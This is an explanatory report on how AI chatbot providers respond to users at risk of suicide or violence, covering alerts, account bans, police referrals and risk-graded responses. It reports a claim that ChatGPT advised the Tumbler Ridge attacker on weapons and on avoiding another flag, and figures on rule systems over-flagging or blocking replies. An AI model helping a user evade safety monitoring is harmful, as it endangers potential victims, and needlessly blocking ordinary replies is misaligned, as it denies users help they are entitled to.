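| Outcome within three months | If not admitted | Increase caused by admission |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |

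Admission therefore nearly doubled both risks. A likely reason is that it disrupted people's lives. Employment and earnings fell, and more people went to a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. Emanuel and colleagues found no sign that admission meaningfully changed the use of outpatient care or prescribed medicines.

These results do not show that involuntary admission is harmful in general. About 43% of the patients were borderline cases, and the study cannot estimate the effect on people whom every physician would admit. Admission may well save lives in that group. The paper is also preliminary and covers one county with a relatively high admission rate. The physicians had met every patient, whereas a chatbot provider has only text.

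Still, the findings matter to a provider considering whether to call emergency services about an ambiguous message, because a user taken to hospital may be one of these borderline cases. A counsellor's call or a friend's visit is a safer first step if there is time. When someone describes immediate danger and nobody else can reach them, the benefit of sending responders is more likely to outweigh the risk.

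According to the study, the hotline official in Allegheny County may reject a report if the caller did not see or hear the worrying behaviour. A trusted contact who has received a ChatGPT alert has not seen any of the conversation, so they may have to speak to the user before anyone will act on their report.

### Privacy, unsafe relatives and silence

The main argument for involving someone else is that a chatbot cannot visit, notice that a person has stopped eating, or stay with them overnight. But users often tell a chatbot things because nobody else will find out. Some of the users Ajmani and colleagues studied feared being judged or becoming a burden, and an alert could cause both.

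Some relatives are also unsafe. A teenager may be distressed because a parent is violent, or because they are gay and expect to be thrown out if the parent learns this. An alert without a transcript would not reveal the reason, but the parent could press the teenager for it. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, which may cause the confrontation the teenager wanted to avoid. Reviewers could look for signs of abuse before they alert a parent and, if they find any, direct the teenager to a counsellor or child protection service instead. OpenAI's guide to parental controls does not mention such an exception.

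Adults can choose someone they trust, which reduces this danger but does not remove it. A controlling partner could insist on being nominated. A contact chosen two years ago might now be an ex-husband. OpenAI could reduce the second problem by asking users every few months whether they still want the same person.

Trusted Contact also involves the privacy of the person who receives the alert. The user gives OpenAI that person's contact details before they have agreed. The contact can decline or withdraw later, and OpenAI says that accepting the role does not make them responsible for keeping the user safe. This may not reassure a contact who doesn't see an alert until the next morning.

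Users may also say less if they know an alert is possible. ChatGPT's warning is honest, but users also learn from it which kinds of message have consequences. A user who wants to avoid another alert could use vaguer language, claim to be writing fiction or move to a chatbot that does not notify anyone. The chatbot would then have less chance to help, and the provider would have less information to act on.

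OpenAI has published nothing that shows how often Trusted Contact leads users to hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT. It could find out by inviting a random half of adult users to set up the feature, then surveying both groups a few months later about whether they had hidden suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT and whether they had told another person about them. Counting flagged messages would not be enough, because the number could fall either because users were safer or because they had learned what not to write.

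## Account restriction and reports to the police

A provider that alerts a friend or a counsellor leaves the user's account open. It can also respond more coercively by ending a conversation, switching off a feature such as image generation, suspending the account, closing it permanently, or reporting the user to the police and sharing the user's words with them.

### Who the restriction protects

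When a user may hurt someone else, restricting the account protects that person by stopping the chatbot from helping with a plan or encouraging it. This can justify a restriction even if it leaves the user worse off. A police report serves the same purpose, because officers can warn the person under threat or look for weapons.

When a user may hurt themselves, closing their account takes the service away from the person the provider is trying to protect. It stops a chatbot that has been giving dangerous replies, but it also removes the helpline banner, the questions about safety and any alert to a trusted contact, which all depend on the user continuing to write. The user may also see the closure as punishment for being honest. A narrower restriction usually makes more sense, such as ending a harmful role-play while keeping a plain support chat open.

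In both cases, once the provider closes the account, it can no longer see whether the user is calming down or making plans, unless they return on an account it recognises. So before it closes an account over possible violence, it needs to decide whether to tell anyone else.

### Ending a conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets the models end conversations, which Anthropic developed mainly as a precaution in case abusive exchanges harm them. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

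When Claude ends a chat, the user can still start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic wrote this rule in August 2025 for two models and has since released newer ones, so the current wording may differ.

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may also temporarily pause the account after several such chats. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the company planned to begin introducing these measures within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs.

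If a user kept talking about hurting a particular person tonight, Claude would, under its rule, keep the conversation open, while ChatGPT might end it. Keeping it open lets the chatbot try to calm the user and lets the provider see what they write next. However, safeguards can weaken over a long exchange, which is a reason to end the chat.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two approaches. A provider could combine them by closing the long conversation and offering a new one that begins with the safety concern.

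### OpenAI's rules for accounts and police reports

OpenAI's procedure for threats to others has become more detailed since August 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes these steps:

1. Automated tools flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
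3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
4. A smaller number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

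The April post mentions police reports only for harm to others. It does not repeat the 2025 statement that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced more gradual restrictions for users who ask for sexual material involving children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behaviour and pointing people towards help. The table compares these restrictions with the two procedures for violence.

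| | Planning violence | Fixating on violence | Seeking child abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Human review, then a ban if the user has committed a bannable offence | ChatGPT can end the chat | ChatGPT ends the chat and shows a warning with support services; OpenAI may suspend the account |
| Further response | Bans on the user's other accounts and attempts to block new ones | Temporary pause after several ended chats | Longer suspension or permanent closure |
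| Police report | If the risk to others is imminent and credible | Under the same test as for planned violence | Possible after repeated violations |

Reports differ on how long OpenAI's first suspension for seeking child abuse material lasts. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says 24 hours. But Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the company has set no standard length.

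Police reports are rare compared with the number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 15 a week, or roughly one for every 60 million weekly users. The company did not give a breakdown by country or outcome, or any figure for an earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell from the total whether its referrals are accurate or whether its revised rule led to more of them.

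At least one referral seems to have identified a real threat. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report based on the German newspaper Bild. An OpenAI employee reviewed the messages, and the company informed the FBI. A court later gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. The case was relatively clear because he had explicitly threatened a particular person.

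### What happened before Tumbler Ridge

The warning in the Tumbler Ridge case was less clear, at least as OpenAI described it. In June 2025 the company's automated system flagged the future attacker's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. Human reviewers then considered whether to close the account and whether to tell the police.

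OpenAI has not published the messages. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the messages described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police (summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*). Mother Jones later claimed that the user had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a real shopping mall. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that Mother Jones did not disclose its sources.

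OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also argued for caution in general because police who arrive unannounced can distress a young person and their family, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026).

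On 10 February 2026 the former account holder, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack. Once her name became public, the company found that she had used a second account and also reported this to the police. Its existing system for detecting banned users who came back had missed her.

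O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers could now recognise a possible imminent risk even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

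Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

People still disagree about how clear the warning was. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's human reviewers advised notifying the police and that doing so could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* summarises the evidence that Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, gave to Britain's inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport, England. He said that experts in the legal team make such judgements and that the process has improved since the Tumbler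 Ridge shooting.

The second account is also in dispute. Mother Jones claims that ChatGPT advised the attacker through it on weapons and on how to avoid another flag. Another Mother Jones article in November led Niki Sharma, British Columbia's departing attorney general, to ask the incoming government to continue the lawsuit (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*, 2026).

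Official investigations may settle some of this. The RCMP's investigation was still open in September. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could have influenced behaviour. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents for the commissioner's investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

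### The trouble with only closing the account

Closing the attacker's account did not stop her from using ChatGPT. If Mother Jones is right about the second account, the attacker also learned to be more careful about what she wrote. OpenAI had judged her dangerous enough to ban but not to report to the police, and it has not described anything else it did in June 2025 to reduce the risk.

OpenAI could have prepared for her return when it closed the account, and it could have reviewed the decision later. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the attack. A provider that changes its referral rule can apply the new version to accounts it has already closed for violence, but O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI did.

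It is less certain that a report to the police would have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report about gun violence might have changed how they saw those visits, or it might only have led to another one. Information was also spread across several organisations. OpenAI had the shooter's chats, the police had their own records, and Roblox, an online gaming platform, had a simulation of a mall shooting that she had made. A report can be valuable because it lets someone put such information together, even if no single piece would justify action.

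### Making a rule from one disaster

Tumbler Ridge is a poor guide to whether OpenAI should report every similar account, because accounts that worried reviewers but led to no attack don't make the news. Suppose a provider closes 5,000 accounts a year over violent scenarios, and five of their owners would go on to attack someone (both numbers are invented). Reporting all 5,000 would give the police a chance to stop five attacks, but it would also mean reporting 4,995 people who were not going to attack anyone, including some novelists, game designers and angry teenagers.

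OpenAI's argument about distressed families is self-serving when the company uses it to explain a failure to warn, but police visits can do real harm. In 2025, Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users also object to the monitoring itself. The technology site Slashdot raised two practical problems: OpenAI may not know where a user is, and a hoaxer could make threats in someone else's name to get police to raid that person's home.

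The new criteria fix a weakness in the old ones, since someone can be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a date. But almost any rule written after Tumbler Ridge would be designed to catch the Tumbler Ridge account. OpenAI could test its rule more fairly by applying it to a random sample of older cases, including harmless ones, then asking police what they found when they followed up OpenAI's reports. The results would show how many people OpenAI reports for each credible threat it finds.

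### Whether people stay away

The gambling industry has the longest experience with account restrictions, mostly ones that gamblers choose themselves. In self-exclusion, a gambler asks operators to refuse their bets for a fixed period. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme applies to all licensed online operators, and users cannot end their exclusion early.

For a 2010 paper, Sarah Nelson and colleagues studied people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most reported gambling less and having fewer gambling problems, but half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded. Nelson and colleagues attributed the benefits more to signing up than to enforcement. They also found better outcomes among people who had treatment or joined a self-help group as well.

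These people had decided to stop and were willing to be interviewed years later, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a provider closes someone's account against their will. The results are more relevant to emotional reliance. A user who wants to stop using a companion app could ask for a three-month lockout, ideally with help finding other things to do in the evenings. No scheme appears to cover several chatbot companies the way GAMSTOP covers gambling sites, so the user could still sign up elsewhere.

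Research on social media has looked at users who were forced to leave a community or platform. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported in 2017 that after Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, more members of those communities than expected stopped using the site, and those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. But a 2021 study by Shiza Ali and colleagues found that people suspended from Twitter or Reddit who had accounts on Gab, a platform with looser rules, became more active and more toxic there, though they could reach fewer people.

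Banning someone from social media can help by shrinking their audience, since much of the harm there comes from what other people read. This matters much less with a chatbot, because someone planning an attack needs no audience. A banned user can also try another company's chatbot or run an openly available model on their own computer, where no provider can ban them.

A provider can make it harder for banned users to return by checking identities or comparing devices and payment details, but checking everyone would reduce the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. These checks are easier to justify for people banned over serious violence, and O'Leary promised to prioritize the highest-risk offenders.

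No study appears to have followed individual users after a provider closed their chatbot accounts. The closest evidence comes from paid volunteers who gave up AI assistants for two weeks and forum users who lost an AI companion when a product changed for everyone, but neither group had just learned that a company considered them dangerous.

### Safeguards when someone loses access

OpenAI's rules on child abuse material contain several safeguards that would be useful in other cases. According to Business Today, OpenAI emails the user the reason for the suspension, its length and a link to appeal. Filing an appeal does not restore access, but the user can sign in again when the suspension ends, unless another restriction applies. OpenAI also accepts appeals against bans for violence.

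When a provider restricts an account, it needs to give reasons specific enough for the user to answer. A novelist who is told only that they broke a rule on violence can't explain that the threatening message was dialogue. But if the provider identifies the exact words that triggered the flag, a dangerous user could learn what to avoid. The provider could identify the conversation and the rule without explaining how its detection works. It should normally warn the user before restricting the account, unless a warning would give them time to act on a threat or open another account.

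ChatGPT hides a chat flagged for child abuse material from the user's history, so the user cannot reread it before appealing. That makes sense for such material, but in a dispute over violent fiction, a reviewer could give the user a copy of the relevant passage with any dangerous instructions removed. People who lose an account should also be able to export their other chats, as Character.AI's teenage users could, because these may contain years of work or a record of a relationship.

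The closure notice should include crisis information, since someone who may hurt others may also be suicidal, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently was. The notice should open without a login and list a crisis line and a service for people who fear they may become violent. OpenAI could base this on the warning about child abuse material, which already directs users to specialist support.

A way to regain full access matters most when the feared harm is to the user. After a self-harm crisis, a provider could offer a limited account without role-play and restore other features in stages. Someone banned for planning violence has a weaker claim to return, but a new review after a fixed period would give people whose circumstances have changed a reason to apply openly instead of secretly creating a new account.

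OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the report will include anonymised examples and relevant data. The most useful details would be how many banned users came back, how many appeals succeeded and what the police found after each referral.

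## Matching the response to the kind and level of risk

A provider that knows the kind and severity of a user's risk still has to choose a response. A helpline number that suits a suicidal user does little for someone in a manic episode. How sure the provider must be before it acts is a separate problem.

### The Columbia scale

The C-SSRS ranks suicidal thoughts on five levels:

1. wishing to be dead
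2. thinking of killing oneself, in general terms
3. thinking about how to do it
4. having some intention of acting on the thoughts
5. having a plan and meaning to carry it out

Level 1 is passive ideation, levels 2 and 3 are active ideation, and levels 4 and 5 involve intent. The scale records suicidal behaviour separately, because someone can prepare for suicide while admitting only to mild thoughts.

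Some evidence supports treating intent as a turning point. In a study of 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, those who had ever reached level 4 or 5 had about three times the odds of another attempt over the following months. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 10.45.

The *Columbia Protocol* (Center of Excellence for Behavioral Health in Nursing Facilities, 2025), a one-page American version for nursing homes, links the answers to actions. The last column of the table lists actions a chatbot provider could take instead.

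| Person's answers | The Center's advice | Possible chatbot response |
|---|---|---|
| Only a wish to be dead | None given | Ask about suicidal thoughts; help the user choose someone to talk to |
| Active thoughts, with or without a method in mind | Seek behavioural health care for further evaluation | Crisis referral; help with arranging an appointment |
| Intent, a plan, or any attempt or preparation | Call or text 988, call 911 or go to an emergency department, and stay with the person | Crisis referral, and an alert to someone who can reach the user |

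If the user who would rather not wake up denies anything more serious, they fall into the first row, and the provider has to decide for itself what they need. At the other end of the table, when a user expresses intent, the advice to stay with the person is a strong reason to involve someone else.

According to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, decisions about care take into account how recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour are, as well as the level of risk. The nursing-home version of the tool marks an attempt or preparation within the past three months as high risk.

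Salvi (2019), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, warns that the scale should not replace a full clinical evaluation. A chatbot provider should be even more careful, because clinicians base the levels on answers to direct questions. If nobody has asked a user about intent, the provider cannot assume they are at level 1 just because they haven't mentioned it.

### An expert panel's choices

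The C-SSRS covers only suicide. Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of risks in *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, asking experts to match each problem to a response. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions, sees a summary of the group's answers and then answers again.

Of the 336 experts invited, 52 took part and 39 completed both rounds. In the first round, the panel rated 14 proposed risk areas for relevance, ranked them by severity and suggested changes. In the second, it rated and ranked a revised list and chose the minimum necessary response to each area from a six-level scale. The scale ran from empathetic listening by the chatbot to giving emergency contact details.

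An area stayed on the list if at least 70% of the panel rated it relevant and the ratings did not vary too much. The final list also had 14 areas. The panel agreed strongly on the ranking, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same order. The table shows the most commonly chosen response for each area, with the area's priority rank in brackets.

| Response | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Emergency contact details | Suicidal ideation (1), suicidal intention and attempts (2), harassment and physical, sexual or psychological abuse (11) |
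| Suggest a mental health professional | Psychotic symptoms (3), aggression or violence towards people (4), self-harm (6), eating disorders (7), bullying (8), depressive symptoms (9), substance addiction (12), post-traumatic stress symptoms (13), behavioural addictions (14) |
| Self-help techniques | Anxious symptoms (10) |
| Active, empathetic listening | Isolation and lack of social support (5) |

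Some lower-priority risks get stronger responses than higher-priority ones. Isolation ranks fifth but gets the mildest response, while abuse ranks eleventh and gets the strongest. This makes sense because the right response depends on what a chatbot can do as well as on severity. A chatbot can listen to a lonely person, but it cannot protect someone from a violent partner. A provider that set the strength of its responses by rank alone would get both cases wrong.

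However, listening may make an isolated user more reliant on the chatbot. Bolpagni and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers risks that come from the user but not harm that the chatbot itself causes.

The mapping also gives suicidal ideation and suicidal intention the same response, so it does not help a provider distinguish a passing wish to be dead from a plan to attempt suicide tonight. The panel ranked ideation higher because a chatbot may be able to catch it before a plan develops. For violence towards others, the panel's response is weaker than OpenAI's procedure, which can lead to a police report. The highest level on the six-level scale was providing emergency contact details, so the panel could not select alerting a relative, limiting use or closing an account.

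The paper seems inconsistent about psychosis. The final table ranks "psychotic symptoms" third, but the text lists "psychotic symptoms (hallucinations and delusions)" among the areas the panel removed. This is most likely a labelling mistake. In the first round, the panel split psychosis into "psychotic symptoms" and "sensory alterations (hallucinations and delusions)", and it probably removed only the second.

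However, the experts' reason for the removal seems to apply to the area they kept as well. They argued that detecting a distorted sense of reality from text requires clinical observation that chatbots cannot provide. They removed manic symptoms for the same reason, so the mapping offers no guidance for a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible.

The panel was also narrow. Of the 52 experts, 49 worked in Italy and 45 were clinical psychologists. Nearly two-thirds had five years' experience or less, and none was a computer scientist. Bolpagni and colleagues suggest that clinicians' scepticism about automation may have biased the results towards human referral. The study recorded what these experts considered appropriate but did not test whether users do better when a chatbot follows that advice.

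### Severity as a rule

A provider that wants to apply such judgements to millions of messages needs more exact instructions. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to write rules that a computer can apply. The rules grade the severity of a user's message as follows:

severity = crisis, if there is any crisis signal

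severity = the higher of distress and impairment, if there is none

Distress and impairment each range from none through mild and moderate to high. Impairment means difficulty with daily life, and it counts only if it is connected to the person's symptoms or state of mind. The crisis signals are:

- thoughts of harming oneself or someone else, or steps towards doing so;
- a mention of lethal means;
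- a question about quantities of medication;
- a sudden rise in distress, if the user sounds hopeless, alone or ready to give up and is talking about their life or themselves.

The severity determines what the chatbot's reply must contain. At moderate severity or above, it must suggest seeing a licensed professional. In a crisis, it must also include 988 or 911. Self-harm without suicidal intent also requires one of those numbers, but does not raise the severity by itself. Separate rules forbid the chatbot from giving medication doses or encouraging self-harm or disordered eating.

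The clinicians decided that someone with moderate distress and moderate impairment should get a more strongly worded reply but stay at moderate severity, so the formula does not add the two together. This keeps several ordinary troubles from being rated as a crisis. But the rules apply to one message and one reply at a time, so someone who stays at a moderate level for six weeks gets the same rating on the last day as on the first.

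The table applies the rules to three invented cases. The ratings for distress and impairment are judgements, and another reader might choose differently.

| Case | Crisis signal | Distress | Impairment | Severity | Reply must include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone writes "I can't take it anymore" about a breakup but is managing at work | No, because they are talking about a relationship | Moderate | Mild | Moderate | A suggestion to see a professional |
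| Someone who has lost their job writes that nothing works and they can't face their life any longer | Yes, hopelessness about their life | High | Moderate | Crisis | 988 or 911, and a suggestion to see a professional |
| Someone who has been awake for two nights feels wonderful and plans to drive until morning | No | None | None | None | Nothing |

The rules sensibly separate the breakup from the crisis but don't account for the danger of the drive. If a reader counted the lost sleep as moderate impairment, the rules would require the reply to suggest seeing a professional, but still not to warn the user against driving.

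### How well the rules worked

Lyu and colleagues used a program to prove that the rules were consistent with one another, for instance that severity reaches crisis only if there is a crisis signal. They also checked that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts led to exactly one outcome. These checks cannot show that the rules are clinically right or that the computer has interpreted a message correctly.

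They then tried the rules on 294 user messages, each paired with a chatbot's reply. A language model answered factual questions about each exchange, a text search looked for 988 or 911, and the rules determined the outcome. For comparison, the same model read the rules and judged each exchange directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 35.4% of cases.

When the model judged directly, it flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one. The rule-based system never made that mistake, but it raised more false crisis alarms. It called for a crisis number in 39 of the 81 cases where the clinicians' labels showed no violation, compared with 23 for the model's direct judgements. Each method missed two of the 13 actual violations.

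In a further test on 500 borderline health questions, the system blocked 16.0% of replies, added a referral to 72.8%, and left 11.2% unchanged. Almost all the added referrals came from messages where the model could not determine the user's level of distress or impairment, because the system treats unknown levels as high. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for deployment.

Even the two clinicians gave the same severity rating to only 59 of 94 messages, although their ratings were within one level on 89. The experts who reviewed MIRROR-Eval also disagreed about some definitions. Written rules don't remove these disagreements, but they let a developer see which fact or rule led to a bad decision and correct it.

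### One ladder or several

A single ladder of responses for every risk would be easier to build and test. It would also keep a provider from putting a user on the wrong ladder, which is useful early on, when a message may fit several kinds of risk.

*A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes a system close to this design. It gives "I feel I may lose control" as an example of moderate risk. At that level, the system blocks the chatbot's ordinary replies and recommends support from a professional or someone the user trusts. But someone who writes that they may lose control might be having a panic attack, thinking of suicide or afraid of hitting their child. The same response may be acceptable in all three cases for a minute or two, but they soon require different kinds of help.

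At higher levels, responses such as ending a chat, closing an account or sending an alert can help with one risk but make another worse. An alert to a relative could save a suicidal user's life, but it could be dangerous if the user believes the relative is poisoning them. Under the rules in Lyu and colleagues' study, a reply to a user who has thoughts of harming someone else must include 988 or 911, which does not warn the person under threat.

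In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system with separate instructions for self-harm and harm to others. The system classifies each message in the context of the conversation, checks possible risks with a second model, and then gives the chatbot the relevant clinical guidance. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, a digital health company.

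Five psychologists rated 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, without knowing which conversations had used the system. They judged whether each response to risk was proportionate, too weak, too strong or missing. With the system, the estimated chance of a proportionate response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. Responses that were too strong became slightly more common with Qwen, rising from 6.5% to 8.1%, and did not clearly change with GPT-5-chat.

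This is encouraging evidence for tailored guidance, but the study cannot show that giving separate instructions for each risk helped. Areias and colleagues compared the whole system with no system, not with a version that gave the same instructions for both risks. They also did not study delusions or emotional reliance.

The first responses should probably be the same for every kind of risk, and the stronger ones should depend on the risk. At first, the chatbot can ask what the user means and avoid encouraging anything harmful. Once the danger is clearer, the provider can choose from responses suited to it. The table gives one possible set of responses, which nobody has tested as a whole.

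| Risk | Early signs | Clear concern | Immediate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Ask directly about suicidal thoughts | Crisis referral; help contacting someone | Keep the chat open and bring in another person |
| Delusion or mania | Ask about sleep; do not endorse the belief | Stop related role-play; suggest a clinician | Involve someone who is not part of the delusion; wind down the chat if the user needs sleep and is not suicidal |
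| Emotional reliance | Remove tactics that discourage leaving; encourage contact with people | Offer a limit the user sets, or a call from staff | Respond to the specific danger, such as suicide |
| Violence towards others | Ask what the user means; refuse help with harm | Human review; restrict harmful features | Report to the police |

When a user faces several risks, the provider should meet the most urgent need and drop any response that would increase another danger. If a man has paranoid beliefs about his mother and talks of killing her, the provider should follow its response to violence, and the chatbot should also stop endorsing his beliefs. Morrin and colleagues describe a gradual decline, so providers should track emotional reliance with its own measure, such as changes over weeks in sleep, chatbot use and contact with others.

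### Climbing or going straight to the right rung

For a chatbot, stepped care would mean starting with a mild response and moving to stronger ones as needed, while matched care, also called stratified care, would mean starting with the response that fits the user's risk.

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in four English psychological therapy services. The trial randomly assigned 30 clinicians to use one approach or the other when they assessed new patients, and 951 patients took part. Low-intensity treatment was up to eight half-hour sessions of supported self-help or similar work, and high-intensity treatment was up to 20 one-hour sessions of psychotherapy.

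In the stratified group, a computer program used information such as symptoms, personality traits and employment to estimate each patient's chance of recovery. It recommended high-intensity treatment for patients with a poor outlook or with certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder. In the stepped group, clinicians followed national guidelines, under which most patients start with low-intensity treatment but some go straight to psychotherapy.

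| Result | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Had high-intensity treatment | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Recovered from depression | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Recovered, among patients with a better outlook | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Recovered, among patients with a poorer outlook | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| Dropped out | 30.6% | 30.7% |

Patients counted as recovered if their score on a questionnaire improved enough to fall below the threshold for depression. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient. The overall difference in recovery was statistically significant, but only patients with a better outlook clearly benefited, which was surprising because the program was meant to help patients with a poorer outlook most. Only 225 patients had a poorer outlook, so the trial could have missed a real benefit for them.

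It's also unclear how much the matching contributed. Far more patients in the stratified group had psychotherapy, and Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the result. They measured outcomes at each patient's last session, which tended to come later in the stratified group. They did not test whether the benefit lasted.

The trial modestly supports choosing a response by need. It provides little evidence about suicidal crises, because the services did not accept people at acute risk of suicide. The patients had also asked for psychotherapy, while a chatbot's higher-level responses may reveal a user's secret or bring the police. Doubling the number of people who get these responses could do more harm than good.

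When a user intends to die tonight, a provider has reason to skip the milder steps, because there is no time to try a break reminder and several helpline referrals first. Emotional reliance usually develops slowly enough for a provider to try a mild response and see whether it works. A sensible rule is to start with the mildest response that could plausibly deal with the danger in the time available.

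### How to test a sequence of responses

A micro-randomised trial can test a single prompt such as a break reminder. A provider could test a whole sequence of responses with a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial. Researchers would randomly assign people to a first response, then randomly assign those who don't improve to different next steps.

A trial for emotional reliance could recruit consenting adults who say chatbot use is replacing sleep or time with other people. Half would start with regular check-ins from the chatbot and half with a phone call from trained staff. After four weeks, researchers would ask about sleep, social contact and loneliness. They would randomly assign those who had not improved after check-ins to either more check-ins or a call. Those who had not improved after a call would get either another call or help setting a daily limit.

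At 12 weeks, the researchers could estimate the result of each strategy. For a strategy that starts with check-ins and adds a call if needed:

share doing well = (share who improve at first × share of them still doing well) + (share who do not × share of them doing well after a call)

As an invented example, suppose 40% of users improve after check-ins, and 80% of those are still doing well at 12 weeks. The other 60% get a call, and 30% of them do well. In total, 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 50%, of users do well. If the second group got more check-ins instead of a call and only 15% of them did well, the total would be 41%. If starting everyone with a call raised the total to 52%, a provider would have to decide whether two more successes per hundred users justify calling all of them instead of 60%.

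This trial would be unethical if it gave anyone in immediate danger a response that clinicians considered inadequate. Every suicidal user should get a direct question, a crisis referral and whatever stronger help the case requires. Researchers could still vary details on which experts reasonably disagree, such as whether a chatbot responds to a declined referral by repeating it at once or by first asking why the user declined. They should agree beforehand when to remove a user from the trial and give individual help.

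### When to move up or down

A ladder of responses also needs rules for what happens after the first one. Three disclosures over three weeks that progress from a wish to be dead towards suicidal intent are a better reason to escalate than twenty flags in one evening, which may all come from a single short story. If the user is getting neither worse nor better, the provider can try a different response at the same level before using a more intrusive one.

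If a user refuses an offer of help, the chatbot should first ask why and offer an alternative, because a refusal does not show that the danger has increased. If the user has expressed intent, however, the provider should bring in another person while the chatbot keeps talking, rather than waste time waiting for a set number of refusals.

The provider should also monitor the chatbot's behaviour. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) groups 810 simulated conversations into four patterns, in which concerning chatbot behaviour stayed rare, built up gradually, appeared early and persisted, or rose and then declined. If the chatbot's behaviour is getting worse while the user's risk is unchanged, the provider should switch the model or start a fresh conversation before restricting the user.

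The chatbot should move to a lower level of response only when there is evidence that the user has improved. A user's silence is weak evidence, since they may have moved to another app. An answer to a direct question about safety is more reassuring, as is hearing that the user has slept or has spoken to someone who will check on them tomorrow. After a recent attempt, one cheerful conversation should not end the extra protection, because the Columbia questions count the past three months as relevant. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* describes clinical stepped care in which patients can move down as well as up as their symptoms change.

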